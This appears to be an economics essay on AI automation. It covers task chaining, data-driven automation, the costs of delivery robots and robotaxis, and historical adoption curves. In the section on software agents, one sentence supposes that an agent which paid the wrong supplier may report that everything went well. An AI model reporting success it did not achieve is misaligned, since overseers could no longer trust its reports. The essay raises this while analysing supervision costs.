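Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two datasets. One covers about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 American occupations, with the tasks in each occupation put into a likely order by a language model. The other covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in the order practitioners recorded. They used conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify the tasks that people already did with AI.

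Steps done with AI clustered together. Runs of consecutive AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. In the occupations, a task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did. That fell to 4 to 6 points when the researchers compared similar occupations or similar kinds of task, which is still large given that only 13% of all tasks involved AI. After those adjustments, whether a task two steps away involved AI made no measurable difference.

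Scattered steps were clearly linked to less use of AI only in the business processes, where a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering went with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less use of AI. In the occupations, the link was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers think this is because a language model guessed the order of the tasks. That explanation is reasonable, but it also favors their theory. They describe all these results as associations. Neighboring tasks might both involve AI because they are alike in ways the comparisons miss.

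The short runs are the more important limitation. The average run was less than one and a half steps, so people were mostly using AI for one step at a time, and the data contain few of the long chains that would save the most time. The conversations come from a dataset released in 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. The theory predicts longer runs in newer data, so newer data would test it better.

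The same model suggests why people keep some trivial tasks. A professor wipes the board after a lecture, although the university could pay someone else much less to do it. Calling in a cleaner and explaining the job would take more of the professor's time than wiping the board. Similarly, an employee may keep a two-minute step that an agent could do, because describing it to the agent takes three minutes.

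### Tasks with too little data

Reordering the steps helps only if AI can do enough of them, and for some tasks it may lack examples to learn from. In *Data-Driven Automation*, every time a person or a machine does a task, it leaves data that can train AI to do that task. A machine's productivity at the task is

f × D^η

where D is the amount of data, f is how useful the data are for that task, and η, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data stop helping. At η = 0.2, ten times as much data makes the machine only 1.6 times as productive.

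Firms automate the tasks with plentiful data first. People keep the rest because, at current computing prices, they can do them more cheaply than an AI that has seen few examples. As workers do these tasks, they gradually produce more data and so in effect train their replacements, but each new example helps less than the last.

In the long run, people's share of tasks shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. At η = 0.5 the share halves each time t doubles, but at η = 0.2 it halves only each time t grows sixteenfold. In the paper's simulation with η = 0.2, machines take over about 95% of tasks quickly and the rest very slowly. If work followed this pattern, fast early progress would be a poor guide to when machines would take over the last tasks.

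The tail gets shorter if data on one task also help with others. Practice at writing emails might help an AI write advertisements, but probably not drive a truck. The paper shows that if every task can benefit from data on every other task, even indirectly through a series of related tasks, machines eventually take over all of them, no matter how useless a task's own data are. How soon this happens depends on how much data on one task help with others. If a few data-rich industries mostly help one another, firms keep investing there, and automation reaches the rest of the economy later. AI might therefore get better at coding and data analysis every year while nursing or plumbing stays almost unchanged for a long time.

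Two assumptions probably make the tail too long. First, the formula for the tail holds computing power fixed, whereas AI companies have been expanding theirs very quickly. If capital grows in the model, economic growth eventually explodes. Second, the model treats data as a by-product, but firms can also produce it deliberately, as AI companies do when they pay lawyers and doctors to write examples. A rare task that matters enough to someone therefore need not wait for data to accumulate.

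Like the chaining model, this model takes the list of tasks as given, so neither can represent phone banking, where customers stopped coming to the branch and the bank had fewer tasks to automate.

### Which tasks redesign removed

Much of the work that disappeared from payrolls was passing on customers' instructions. A caller told the operator whom to call, and the operator plugged in a wire. A customer handed a check to a teller, who recorded the deposit. Phone companies and banks gave customers a way to enter these instructions themselves, so neither had to build a machine that could listen like an operator or look after a customer like a teller.

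In a sense the task moved to customers, who now dial their own calls and photograph their own checks. Some callers resented having to dial, and Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some businesses may have hired secretaries to dial for them. Moving a task to customers works when it's quick, they have the right equipment, and mistakes are easy to fix, as with a misdialed call.

Requests that didn't fit a standard form were harder to remove. A caller who needed help in an emergency, or who knew a name but not a number, still wanted an operator, and a small business with an unusual problem still wanted a banker. Much of the task in these cases is working out what the customer needs. Agents may change this more than dials or phone apps could, because they can ask questions and respond to the answers. The number of these requests that still reach a person is therefore a better measure of progress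 than the number of standard forms agents fill in.

To remove a task, a firm also needs control over the other parts of the process. AT&T could redesign the telephone, the exchange and the numbers because it owned them all, and it still needed decades. Banks had to wait for their customers to buy smartphones. A firm that uses agents often controls less than AT&T did. For example, it wouldn't need to call a supplier that has changed its bank details if the supplier updated them through a secure account. The firm can build that system, but it can't make thousands of suppliers use it, and until they do, someone still has to make the calls.

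Redesigning equipment can also remove physical steps, as when a robotaxi has doors that close themselves. Such a change can take a long time to become worth its cost, as it did in AT&T's small towns. Other tasks stay with people because of law or personal trust. For example, a hospital can reorganize everything else about prescribing and still need a doctor to sign the prescription.

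## Do cheap human workers hold machines back? Delivery robots and robotaxis

If a firm can't eliminate a leftover task by redesigning the work, it has to pay someone to do it. Low wages reduce the savings from replacing people, as the break-even rule implies, but they also make the machine cheaper to run, because the firm pays less for the steps the machine can't do. Companies with delivery robots and robotaxis face both effects, and enough of their prices are public to estimate roughly how large each one is.

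### One delivery, step by step

BTW Media argues that a robot-delivery company really sells an order that the app, the restaurant, the customer and the city will all accept, which takes more than a smooth trip along the sidewalk. On a typical sidewalk robot the work divides up like this:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing a robot for the order | The delivery app's software |
| Loading | Restaurant staff, who carry the food outside and unlock the robot |
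| Traveling along the sidewalk | The robot, or on some fleets a remote driver |
| Crossing roads | The robot, sometimes with help from a remote supervisor |
| Handover | The customer, who comes out and unlocks the compartment |
| Freeing a stuck robot | A remote supervisor, or a worker who goes to the spot |
| Charging, cleaning and repair | Technicians |

A courier does everything between the restaurant's counter and the customer's door. A robot takes over the travel, which is the longest part, but leaves a short task at each end to restaurant staff and customers, usually without pay from the app. This works much as it did when telephone callers took over dialing from operators, but it is harder for a kitchen in the dinner rush or a customer on the twentieth floor.

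A delivery robot might need human help when it crosses a road. Starship Technologies (2026) announced in April that its robots had made 10 million deliveries, traveled 22 million kilometers and crossed roads about 200 million times, an average of 2.2 kilometers and 20 crossings per delivery. If a robot needed help at one crossing in a thousand, about 2% of deliveries would involve a human assist, in which a person steps in on site or remotely. At one crossing in a hundred, the share would be 18%.

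Some delivery robots need a person to drive them for the whole trip. In *Will Robots Finally Make Food Delivery Cheap?*, Yglesias (2026) describes seeing two robots labeled "Human Operated" outside a Thai restaurant in Washington. They belonged to Coco Robotics, whose employees drive them from a dashboard. These pilots never look for parking or make an empty trip back, and they can drive a robot in one city and then one in another.

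Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes. A pilot who earns $18 an hour and drives one robot at a time costs $6 per delivery. If the robots improved until one pilot could supervise ten of them, the cost would fall to 60 cents. But hiring pilots in another country for $2 an hour would cut it to 67 cents without any improvement in the robots. Yglesias recalls that Kiwibot, another robot company, paid its pilots in Colombia roughly $2 an hour in 2019.

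Cheap remote workers can therefore put more robots on the street while weakening the financial reason to make them autonomous. Having each pilot supervise ten robots instead of one saves $5.40 per delivery when pilots cost $18 an hour, but only 60 cents when they cost $2 an hour. Coco still says it is moving toward full autonomy, and its pilots produce the driving data its autonomous system will learn from.

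### Five dollars to load a robot

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, unveiled its own robot, Dot, in September 2025. Dot is shaped like a large stroller and drives itself on roads and sidewalks at up to 20 miles an hour. It can carry six pizzas but can't pick them up itself.

In the summer of 2026, DoorDash offered some of its drivers about $5 to load an order into a delivery robot (Gil, 2026, *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots*). Devena Bybee, a driver in Mesa, Arizona, went about two miles to a restaurant, collected the order and put it inside a Dot robot waiting in the parking lot. She had to photograph each step. The job took about five minutes.

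The British bank Barclays puts the cost of a robot delivery at $5 to $7 in places that adopted robots early, which is $3 to $4 less than a courier costs (Siddarth S, 2026, *Robots, drones could slash global food delivery costs to $1 per order*, Reuters). Wallstreetcn's *Can't Beat AI?* (2026) gives the bank's courier figure as $9 to $10. The table uses the middle of each range, $6 for the robot and $9.50 for the courier.

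| Who loads the robot | Robot | Loading | Total | Compared with a courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff, always | $6 | none | $6 | $3.50 cheaper |
| A paid driver, one order in ten | $6 | $0.50 | $6.50 | $3 cheaper |
| A paid driver, every order | $6 | $5 | $11 | $1.50 more expensive |
| A paid driver, every order, once robots cost $1 | $1 | $5 | $6 | $3.50 cheaper |

Paying a driver $5 to load an order wipes out the saving on that order. Across the fleet, the saving disappears only if drivers load about 70% of orders. The share is probably far lower, since DoorDash described the offers as a "limited pilot" to support restaurants during busy periods and give drivers another way to earn. Robert Bruno, a professor of labor relations whom Gil cites, suggests that some restaurants may also find it cheaper to leave the loading to DoorDash's contractors than to use their own staff.

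The last row of the table uses Barclays' long-run estimate of $1 per robot delivery. At that price, DoorDash could pay someone $5 to load every order and still spend less than it does on couriers. Loading takes only minutes but would then make up more than four-fifths of the cost, so the company would have a strong incentive to eliminate the task, perhaps with a hatch in the restaurant's wall.

Little of the $5 pays for putting a bag in a robot. If a restaurant employee earning $18 an hour did it in two minutes, it would cost 60 cents. The rest pays for a driver to stop what she is doing and travel to the restaurant. If someone has to come from elsewhere to do the work a robot can't, even a tiny task can cost nearly as much as the trip the robot was supposed to save.

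Barclays' figures are broad averages, and a 350-pound robot that drives on roads may cost more than a small one on a sidewalk. The figures also may not include the cost of recovering robots that run into trouble. When DoorDash launched Dot, Klebanov (2025) reported that nobody could operate it remotely, so a Dot in trouble would need a visit from field staff. One visit could cost as much as the savings on a dozen deliveries.

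None of this has stopped DoorDash from expanding. According to Pulse 2.0's *DoorDash*, the company expects Dot to handle a high-single-digit percentage of orders in its largest test market by the end of 2026, and the average Dot now makes more deliveries a day. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026) reports that Anna Powell, a DoorDash manager, told a Salt Lake City board that Dot could also take orders that drivers would normally decline. Dot is best suited to trips under four miles. Couriers aren't a cheap alternative to a robot for orders they won't accept at the price offered, even in a city with many couriers.

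Customers have seen little of the saving so far. Yglesias notes that DoorDash charges the same delivery fee for Dot as for a driver, although it refunds the tip. Barclays expects robots to add about $16 billion a year to delivery platforms' profits, based on a saving of $4 per order. That implies about four billion robot deliveries a year. If fees stay the same, robots will mostly take over existing deliveries. Lower fees could create new orders, just as banks opened more branches when branches became cheaper. Some of those orders would go to couriers.

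### Paying people to shut car doors

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a similar problem at the end of a trip, because its cars can't move if a passenger leaves a door open. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes a DoorDash driver in Atlanta who was offered $6.25 to go to a car and another $5 to close its door. In Los Angeles, Waymo has used Honk, an app for tow-truck drivers, who have reported earning up to $24 per door. Some spent up to an hour looking for the car.

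Both payments are high for closing a door, but they add little to the average cost of a ride. Waymo says door problems are "not too common". If they happen on one trip in 200, the average cost is about 6 cents a trip at $11.25 per door and 12 cents at $24. Dot's loading payment would be unaffordable because every order needs loading, whereas most robotaxi passengers shut the door themselves.

Min reported in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* that the company expects future vehicles to close their own doors, without giving a date. The price of human help affects how soon that change is worth making. A car that makes 20 trips a day would need about 37 door closings a year at the rate above. If a self-closing door added $1,000 to the price of the car, it would pay for itself in about two and a half years where people charge $11.25 per closing, and in 14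 months where they charge $24. Cheap labor therefore slows the redesign, but it also lets Waymo launch the service before self-closing doors are ready.

This arithmetic assumes that calls for help arrive at a steady rate. During a power failure in San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on their own, but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed cars added to the congestion.

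Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every five hours, and a person takes one minute to respond. Four people can handle that. If an outage makes every car need help six times an hour, the company needs 100 people at once. A company whose cars rarely need help may still have to keep many people on call, or accept that the cars will sometimes stop.

### A growing fleet and a half-idle one

Starship has more than 3,000 robots in eight countries. Starship Technologies (2026) estimated in June that its robots make roughly one in five home grocery deliveries in Finland. Barclays, by comparison, thinks robots and drones handle less than 1% of food-delivery orders worldwide.

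In the same announcement, Starship said it would leave American university campuses, where it had operated on more than 65 sites, and move over 1,200 robots, about two-fifths of its fleet, to grocery and hot-food delivery in cities. Campuses are easy for robots because they have wide paths and little traffic, and Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, said the company gained its early experience there. He said the value is greatest in groceries. A campus robot may often replace a student's unpaid walk to the dining hall, while a grocery robot replaces a paid courier.

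Heinla also said that Starship's robots deliver groceries for $3 to $4 less than couriers do. Barclays had estimated the same range, and Starship quoted that estimate in April, so Heinla's figure probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The robots also don't seem very busy. By Starship's figures, its fleet crosses roads 125,000 times a day, and at 20 crossings per delivery that comes to about 6,250 deliveries, or two per robot per day.

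Serve Robotics, which split off from Uber in 2021, has about 2,000 robots in the United States. An average of 812 made deliveries each day in the first quarter of 2026 and 792 in the second, according to Serve Robotics (2026). Those counts include indoor robots from a hospital-robot company that Serve bought, so even fewer made deliveries on sidewalks.

In the second quarter, Serve took in $3.2 million and spent $12.0 million providing its services, before research and office costs. Its robots were available for an average of 9,809 hours a day. Each available hour brought in about $3.60 and cost about $13.50, or about $22 with Serve's separate operations expense, which covers much of the cost of running the fleet in each city. These averages combine hospital work with food delivery, and nearly half of the food-delivery revenue came from advertising on the robots. Still, the robots earned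 far less per hour than they cost. Even if a robot costs less per trip than a courier, it saves no money while it waits for an order.

In November 2025, Serve Robotics (2025) projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in 2026. It later set a target of about $26 million, then cut it in August 2026 to between $9 million and $10 million. Its deliveries for Uber Eats fell after growing for 17 quarters in a row. The agreement with Uber runs out in early 2027, and Serve told analysts it didn't expect to renew it unless the two companies agreed on a better way of working. CFi.CN's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026), a Chinese report on Serve's new partnership with the delivery app Grubhub, adds that Uber has sold all its shares in Serve.

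On the call with analysts, Serve Robotics' chief executive, Ali Kashani, described disagreements with Uber over which orders should go to robots, how to mix robots with human couriers and who decides (Serve Robotics, 2026). He did not blame customers or the robots' driving. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is more believable because Serve's revenue from DoorDash grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter with the same kind of robot.

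Kashani also said that almost two-thirds of delivery orders in Serve's areas can't go by robot because restaurants' systems are hard to connect. Serve's answer is a countertop device called Beacon, which has its own cellular connection and needs only power from the restaurant. If Kashani's figure is right, the connection between the kitchen and the robot limits Serve more than couriers' wages do, because higher wages would make each robot delivery more valuable but wouldn't connect any more restaurants.

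DoorDash has an advantage because it runs Dot on the same routing system, merchant tools and customer app that it uses for its drivers. Like AT&T, which owned both the telephones and the exchanges, it can change both sides of the handover, while Serve has to negotiate with whoever controls the orders. Even DoorDash finds the handover difficult. When it announced its drone service, which needs a similar system for getting food on board, it said "the harder problem is the infrastructure and integration on the ground".

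Serve's latest results don't show whether its new partners can replace Uber. Third-quarter revenue was $2.83 million (Sanders, 2026, *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*), down from the second quarter but enough to bring the total for the year to the bottom of the reduced range.

Neither Starship nor Serve has published how often people assist its robots, which would be the most informative figure on the human labor in its deliveries. Starship says its robots work "without active human supervision," while Serve keeps trained supervisors on hand. When an analyst asked how Serve measures its robots' autonomy, Kashani promised more detail later and gave no figures.

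A case study by the chipmaker NVIDIA gives Serve's delivery completion rate as 99.8%. BTW Media points out that a completed delivery may still have needed a remote supervisor, a phone call to the restaurant or a worker to rescue the robot. The rate doesn't measure how autonomous the robots are, since a fleet driven entirely by people could match it.

Two much larger companies, Amazon and FedEx, ended their delivery robot programs in October 2022. Amazon had begun testing Scout, a six-wheeled robot about the size of a cooler, near Seattle in 2019, with an employee walking beside it. FedEx had introduced Roxo, which could climb curbs and steps, the same year. Amazon said parts of Scout weren't meeting customers' needs, and FedEx said Roxo didn't offer enough value in the near term.

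Amazon's ordinary drivers were probably hard to beat because they carry so many parcels at once. A van driver who costs $25 an hour and makes 20 stops an hour costs $1.25 per stop. A food courier on the same pay who completes two orders an hour costs $12.50 per order, so robots compete much better against the courier. The case for a robot depends on the labor cost per delivery, which can be low even at a high wage if the worker makes enough deliveries in an hour.

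### Where couriers cost more

The clearest way to make couriers expensive is to set minimum pay. New York City requires delivery apps to pay restaurant couriers a minimum hourly rate, which rose from $17.96 before tips in December 2023 to $21.44 in April 2025. Seattle has set minimum pay by the minute and the mile since January 2024. In its first year, the rule required 44 cents a minute and 74 cents a mile, or at least $11.02 for a 20-minute, three-mile delivery.

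On Barclays' numbers, Seattle looks like an excellent place for a delivery robot. The case for robots in New York is less clear because the city is so dense. Short distances help robots, but they also let a courier on a bicycle carry several orders at once, which reduces the robot's advantage. At $21.44 an hour, a courier costs $10.72 per order at two orders an hour, $7.15 at three and $5.36 at four.

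Cities also have to allow the machines. When FedEx showed an early version of Roxo on Manhattan's sidewalks in 2019, New York's transportation department ordered it off. Washington issued permits to Serve and Coco in July 2026, but only for robots that weigh at most 275 pounds without cargo, travel at most 10 miles an hour and stay on sidewalks, crosswalks and alleys. Dot would exceed both the weight and speed limits.

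Strict pay rules don't fully explain where companies deploy delivery robots. DoorDash launched Dot in the Phoenix area, which has no courier pay rule but does have wide roads and little rain, and is now testing it in the snow in Salt Lake City. California does fit the idea that expensive labor attracts robots. The state guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage for the time they spend on deliveries. DoorDash has expanded Dot to Fremont, according to Chain Store Age, and Los Angeles has 500 of Serve's robots, a quarter of the company's fleet.

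Comparisons between countries support the idea somewhat better. Barclays found that robots already save money in places with high labor costs, and it expects companies in Southeast Asia and the Middle East to benefit later than DoorDash. Where a courier costs $2 per order, a robot that costs $6 per order can't compete, and one that costs $1 saves only a dollar. Starship's success in Finland, where wages are high, also fits the idea. China fits less well, since Barclays expects its largest food-delivery company, Meituan, to be among the first to benefit although Chinese couriers earn much less than American ones. Meituan has invested heavily in its own machines, which can make up for some of the difference in wages.

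These few places differ in weather, streets and law as well as pay. A fair test would compare similar cities before and after one of them raised couriers' pay, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with towns that switched to dial telephones. Robots are still too rare for such a test to show much.

Pay rules can also raise the cost of the people who help robots. DoorDash's Tasks app pays drivers for small jobs such as closing Waymo doors or filming household chores to train robots. *DoorDash workers now training the robots that may replace them* (2026) reports that DoorDash does not offer the app in California, New York, Seattle or Colorado, most likely because these places regulate gig work more than most. If so, the rules that make couriers expensive also make it harder to hire someone for five minutes to help a robot. The higher cost of couriers matters far more as long as robots need help only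 occasionally.

The evidence suggests that cheap workers do hold robots back, but mainly in countries where couriers cost only a few dollars per order. Barclays thinks robots already cost $3 to $4 less per delivery than couriers in expensive markets, yet they handle less than 1% of orders worldwide. The bank expects about 2% by 2030 and 10% by 2035. If couriers' wages were the main obstacle, robots would be spreading much faster where they already cost less. The more immediate obstacles there are unconnected restaurants, permits, idle robots and disagreements over who controls the orders.

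### What carries over to software agents

A software agent avoids several of these costs because it isn't a physical machine. Nobody has to charge, clean or retrieve it. A firm that wants another copy needs only more computing power, while a robot company has to build another machine. Serve pays for its robots' depots and maintenance whether or not orders arrive, but an idle agent costs almost nothing. Low use, which badly hurts Serve's finances, should therefore be much less of a problem for agents, though a firm still has to recover the cost of integrating them.

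People can also help an AI agent over the internet. If an employee who earns $40 an hour needs two minutes to approve an agent's work, the approval costs $1.33, and nobody has to drive two miles to a restaurant. Like Coco's pilots, the person can be anywhere, so a firm could hire cheap remote workers to do the steps an agent can't. This would speed up adoption, but it would also give firms and AI companies less reason to automate those last steps, because they would save little by doing so.

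But some assists will still cost much more than the task alone would, because a person first has to understand the case, much as a delivery worker first has to drive to the restaurant. A manager might need ten seconds to approve a refund but ten minutes to read the customer's history first, at a cost of nearly $7. Firms can reduce this by having the agent prepare a short summary or by giving each reviewer similar cases in a row. Neither is possible if the approval depends on something that only one busy person knows.

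AI agents can also run into the trouble Serve has with restaurants. An agent that handles invoices well is useless for suppliers whose invoices it can't reach, just as a robot is useless to a restaurant that can't send it orders. Beacon avoids the restaurant's own systems, and agents that work through the same screens as employees could do something similar for old business software. A firm that rents its agents from one company and keeps its data with another may still have Serve's problem with Uber, because the company that controls the data can decide which work the agents get.

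The San Francisco outage may be a better guide to agents than to cars. If a firm runs a thousand copies of one agent and a supplier changes its website overnight, all of them could stop at once. Most human clerks would work around the change without asking anyone. The number of people a firm keeps on call therefore depends on its worst day as well as the average rate of assists.

Failures are also harder to see in software. A robotaxi can detect an open door and request help, and people can see a robot stuck on a curb, but an agent that has paid the wrong supplier may report that everything went well. As with the agent whose failures were unpredictable, the firm would have to check all of the agent's work, so the agent could cost more to supervise than a robotaxi even if it needed help no more often.

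## How long adoption takes, and whether AI is faster

Delivery robots are still rare in cities where they already cost less than couriers. Delays like this are normal with new technologies. Economists have measured them for inventions from corn seed to the internet, and those measurements help in judging whether AI is spreading unusually fast.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of people or firms that use a new technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Economists often describe this S shape with the logistic curve

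p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where p is the share using the technology in year t, a sets the starting level and b sets the speed.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the number of users per non-user. The odds equal e^(a + bt), so they grow by the same factor every year. At b = 0.4, that growth is about half each year. Adoption then rises from 10% to 14% in a year near the start, and from 50% to 60% in a year in the middle.

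Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises the ratio of users to non-users from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so this takes 4.4/b years, or 11 years at b = 0.4 and 4.4 years at b = 1.

The S-shaped adoption curve has at least two possible explanations. Users may tell their neighbors about a technology, so that it spreads fastest when there are many users and many non-users. Or adopters may differ in how much they would gain, so that a falling price makes the technology worthwhile first for a few of them, then for the large middle group, then for the rest. AT&T converted its telephone exchanges roughly in order of market size, which suggests that differences in gains mattered more than word of mouth in that case.

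The curve can mislead forecasters because it assumes that everyone eventually adopts. If some never do, the formula needs a ceiling below 100%, which nobody knows in advance. The curve also leaves out the years between the invention and the first useful product.

### Corn seed

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each American state and farming district. Hybrid seed comes from crossing different strains of corn and gives higher yields. He compared when each place's curve started, how steep it was and where it leveled off.

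In Iowa, b was about 1, and hybrid seed went from 10% to 90% of the corn land in roughly four years in the late 1930s. Alabama reached 10% more than a decade after Iowa, and hybrid seed then spread much more slowly there.

Griliches attributed much of the difference in steepness to profit. If hybrid seed raises yields by 15%, a farmer who gets 60 bushels an acre gains nine bushels and one who gets 20 gains three, though both pay the same for the seed. Adoption started late in the South because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region's climate and soil, and seed companies began where they could sell the most. Southern farmers were waiting for seed that suited them, much as a firm today might wait for an agent that works with its software.

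Hybrid corn also took a long time to develop. According to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), serious research began in the first years of the twentieth century, but farmers did not plant hybrids on a substantial commercial scale until the early 1930s.

Sutch argues in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in the mid-1930s, and that a Department of Agriculture campaign and the droughts of 1934 and 1936 persuaded many farmers to plant them. Better varieties then kept adoption going. His account casts more doubt on profit as an explanation for early adoption than for later adoption.

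Iowa's four years are close to the fastest that any production technology has spread, and farmers had to change little. They bought different seed and planted it in the same fields with the same equipment.

### Electric motors

Factories had to change much more to benefit from electric motors. The economic historian Paul David described these changes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

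A nineteenth-century factory had one steam engine, which turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several stories high to keep the machines close to the engine, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. At first, many owners who bought electric motors replaced the steam engine with one or a few large motors and kept the shafts and belts. The switch saved some fuel.

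The larger gains came from putting a small motor on each machine. A factory without shafts could be a light, single-story building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But this required a new building or a thorough reconstruction of the old one, and most owners' existing buildings still worked. The first industries to change were growing ones, such as carmaking and electrical machinery, which were building new factories anyway. Electricity also stayed expensive for many factories until the 1910s.

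Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. That implies a b of about 0.15, or 30 years to go from 10% to 90%. In the 1920s factory productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than before, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the growth in motor capacity. This is a statistical association across industries, so other changes, such as new management methods, may account for some of it.

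The same source of power therefore gave small savings for decades, and large ones only after manufacturers redesigned their factories. That redesign is the kind of hidden investment that produces the productivity J-curve.

### Arrival and heavy use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

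The 45-year figure is a poor forecast for AI in the United States. It includes poor countries that waited much longer than rich ones, so it is too long for a country where companies develop the technology. It also covers only the time until a technology arrives, and widespread use can take decades more.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) measured when technologies arrived in a country separately from how much people there used them. They fitted curves for 25 major technologies in 139 countries. The curves for a given technology have a similar shape in every country, but they lie further to the right where the technology came later, and lower where people use less of it even long after it came. They found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on how soon technologies arrive, while falling further behind on how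 much they use them.

The S-curve describes the share of people who have adopted a technology much better than it describes how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that usage does not follow a logistic S-curve. The share of households with a telephone can't exceed 100%, but the number of calls per household can keep rising. An S-curve fitted to AI adoption is therefore not a reliable forecast of how much work will be done with AI.

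### Generative AI against the PC and the internet

American households have adopted new products faster over time. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that the time a product took to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If that trend had continued, a product launched in 2022 would have taken about eight years to reach 10% and 13 years to reach 70%. ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans, counting weekly users, in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. The comparison is rough because the trend covers households and includes only products that eventually reached 70%, but these flaws are too small to explain a six-year gap in reaching 10%.

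Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. Their first surveys found that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer about 20% three years after its first mass-market model. At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer, and its lead came from use outside work.

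These early figures are out of date. Bick and colleagues estimate that 62% of adults were using generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024 on the current version of the survey.

In the quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the share of employed adults using generative AI for their jobs rose from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 45.2% a year later, which gives a slope, b, of 0.42. If b stays the same and the ceiling is 100%, the share will reach 90% in early 2032.

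This forecast is fragile because it depends on the curve's shape and on the assumed ceiling. The same curve, extended backward, puts adoption at 10% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so adoption must have been much faster at first than it is now. If only 70% of workers will ever have a use for generative AI, the same two figures give a b of 0.60, and adoption would reach 63% of workers, nine-tenths of that ceiling, by early 2029.

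American businesses have moved at a similar pace. When the Census Bureau first asked them about AI in September 2023, 3.7% were using it to produce goods or services (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). After the Bureau broadened the question, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). It has since risen to 25.0%, which is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier, according to Lichtenberg. Businesses now expect the share to reach 28.2% within another six months, if that figure includes current users, as it appears to.

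The table puts these records on the same scale, assuming a ceiling of 100% in every case.

| Measure | Period | b | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa corn land planted with hybrid seed | late 1930s | about 1 | 4 |
| Factory power from electric motors | 1899–1919 | 0.15 | 30 |
| US workers using generative AI | 2025–2026 | 0.42 | 10 |
| US businesses using AI | late 2025 to late 2026 | about 0.4 | 10 to 11 |
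| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2024–2026 | 0.26 | 17 |

AI at work is spreading much faster than electric motors did and much more slowly than hybrid corn did in Iowa. The last row is the most speculative because it measures the amount of use, which tends not to follow an S-curve. At the pace in that row, AI would assist half of all work hours in about ten years.

### Why the surveys disagree

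Survey figures for American AI use in the past year range from 16% to 78%, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted as use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% every day. All three shares have grown. Only 21% used it at all in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and 12% used it daily in the fall of 2025.

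Surveys also define AI differently. The Census Bureau gives voice recognition and machine learning as examples in its questions, so a business whose only AI is dictation software can truthfully answer yes. Bick and colleagues ask only about generative AI.

Because large firms employ so many people, the share of firms that use AI differs from the share of workers those firms employ. According to Allen, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. In the Census Bureau's winter survey, Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

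Weighting by employment explains only part of the largest disagreement, the 60-point gap between the 78% in the Atlanta Federal Reserve's survey of executives and the Census Bureau's 18%. The Atlanta survey also weights its replies by employment. Allen thought the mix of large and small firms in each sample explained a considerable part of the gap, but weighting the Census Bureau's replies by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points.

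Differences in who replies probably explain much of the rest. Executives may know about projects that a bookkeeper filling in a government form has never heard of, and Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, when central banks and a university put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, 69% said their businesses used AI. The Census Bureau found 18% that same winter. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) found that one in five employees couldn't say whether their employer had brought in AI tools. About 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau asked responded. Bonney and colleagues had a large sample of about 117,000 replies, but businesses that reply may differ from those that don't.

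### Counting agents separately

Very few surveys separate agents from chat assistants. One that does is from CrewAI, which sells software for building agents. It asked 500 senior executives, and 65% said their organizations already used agents, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). In the same survey, 81% described adoption as fully scaled or expanding across teams, which is hard to reconcile with the 65% figure unless the two questions covered different groups of respondents. The executives worked for large companies, and CrewAI gains if other companies believe that everyone is buying agents.

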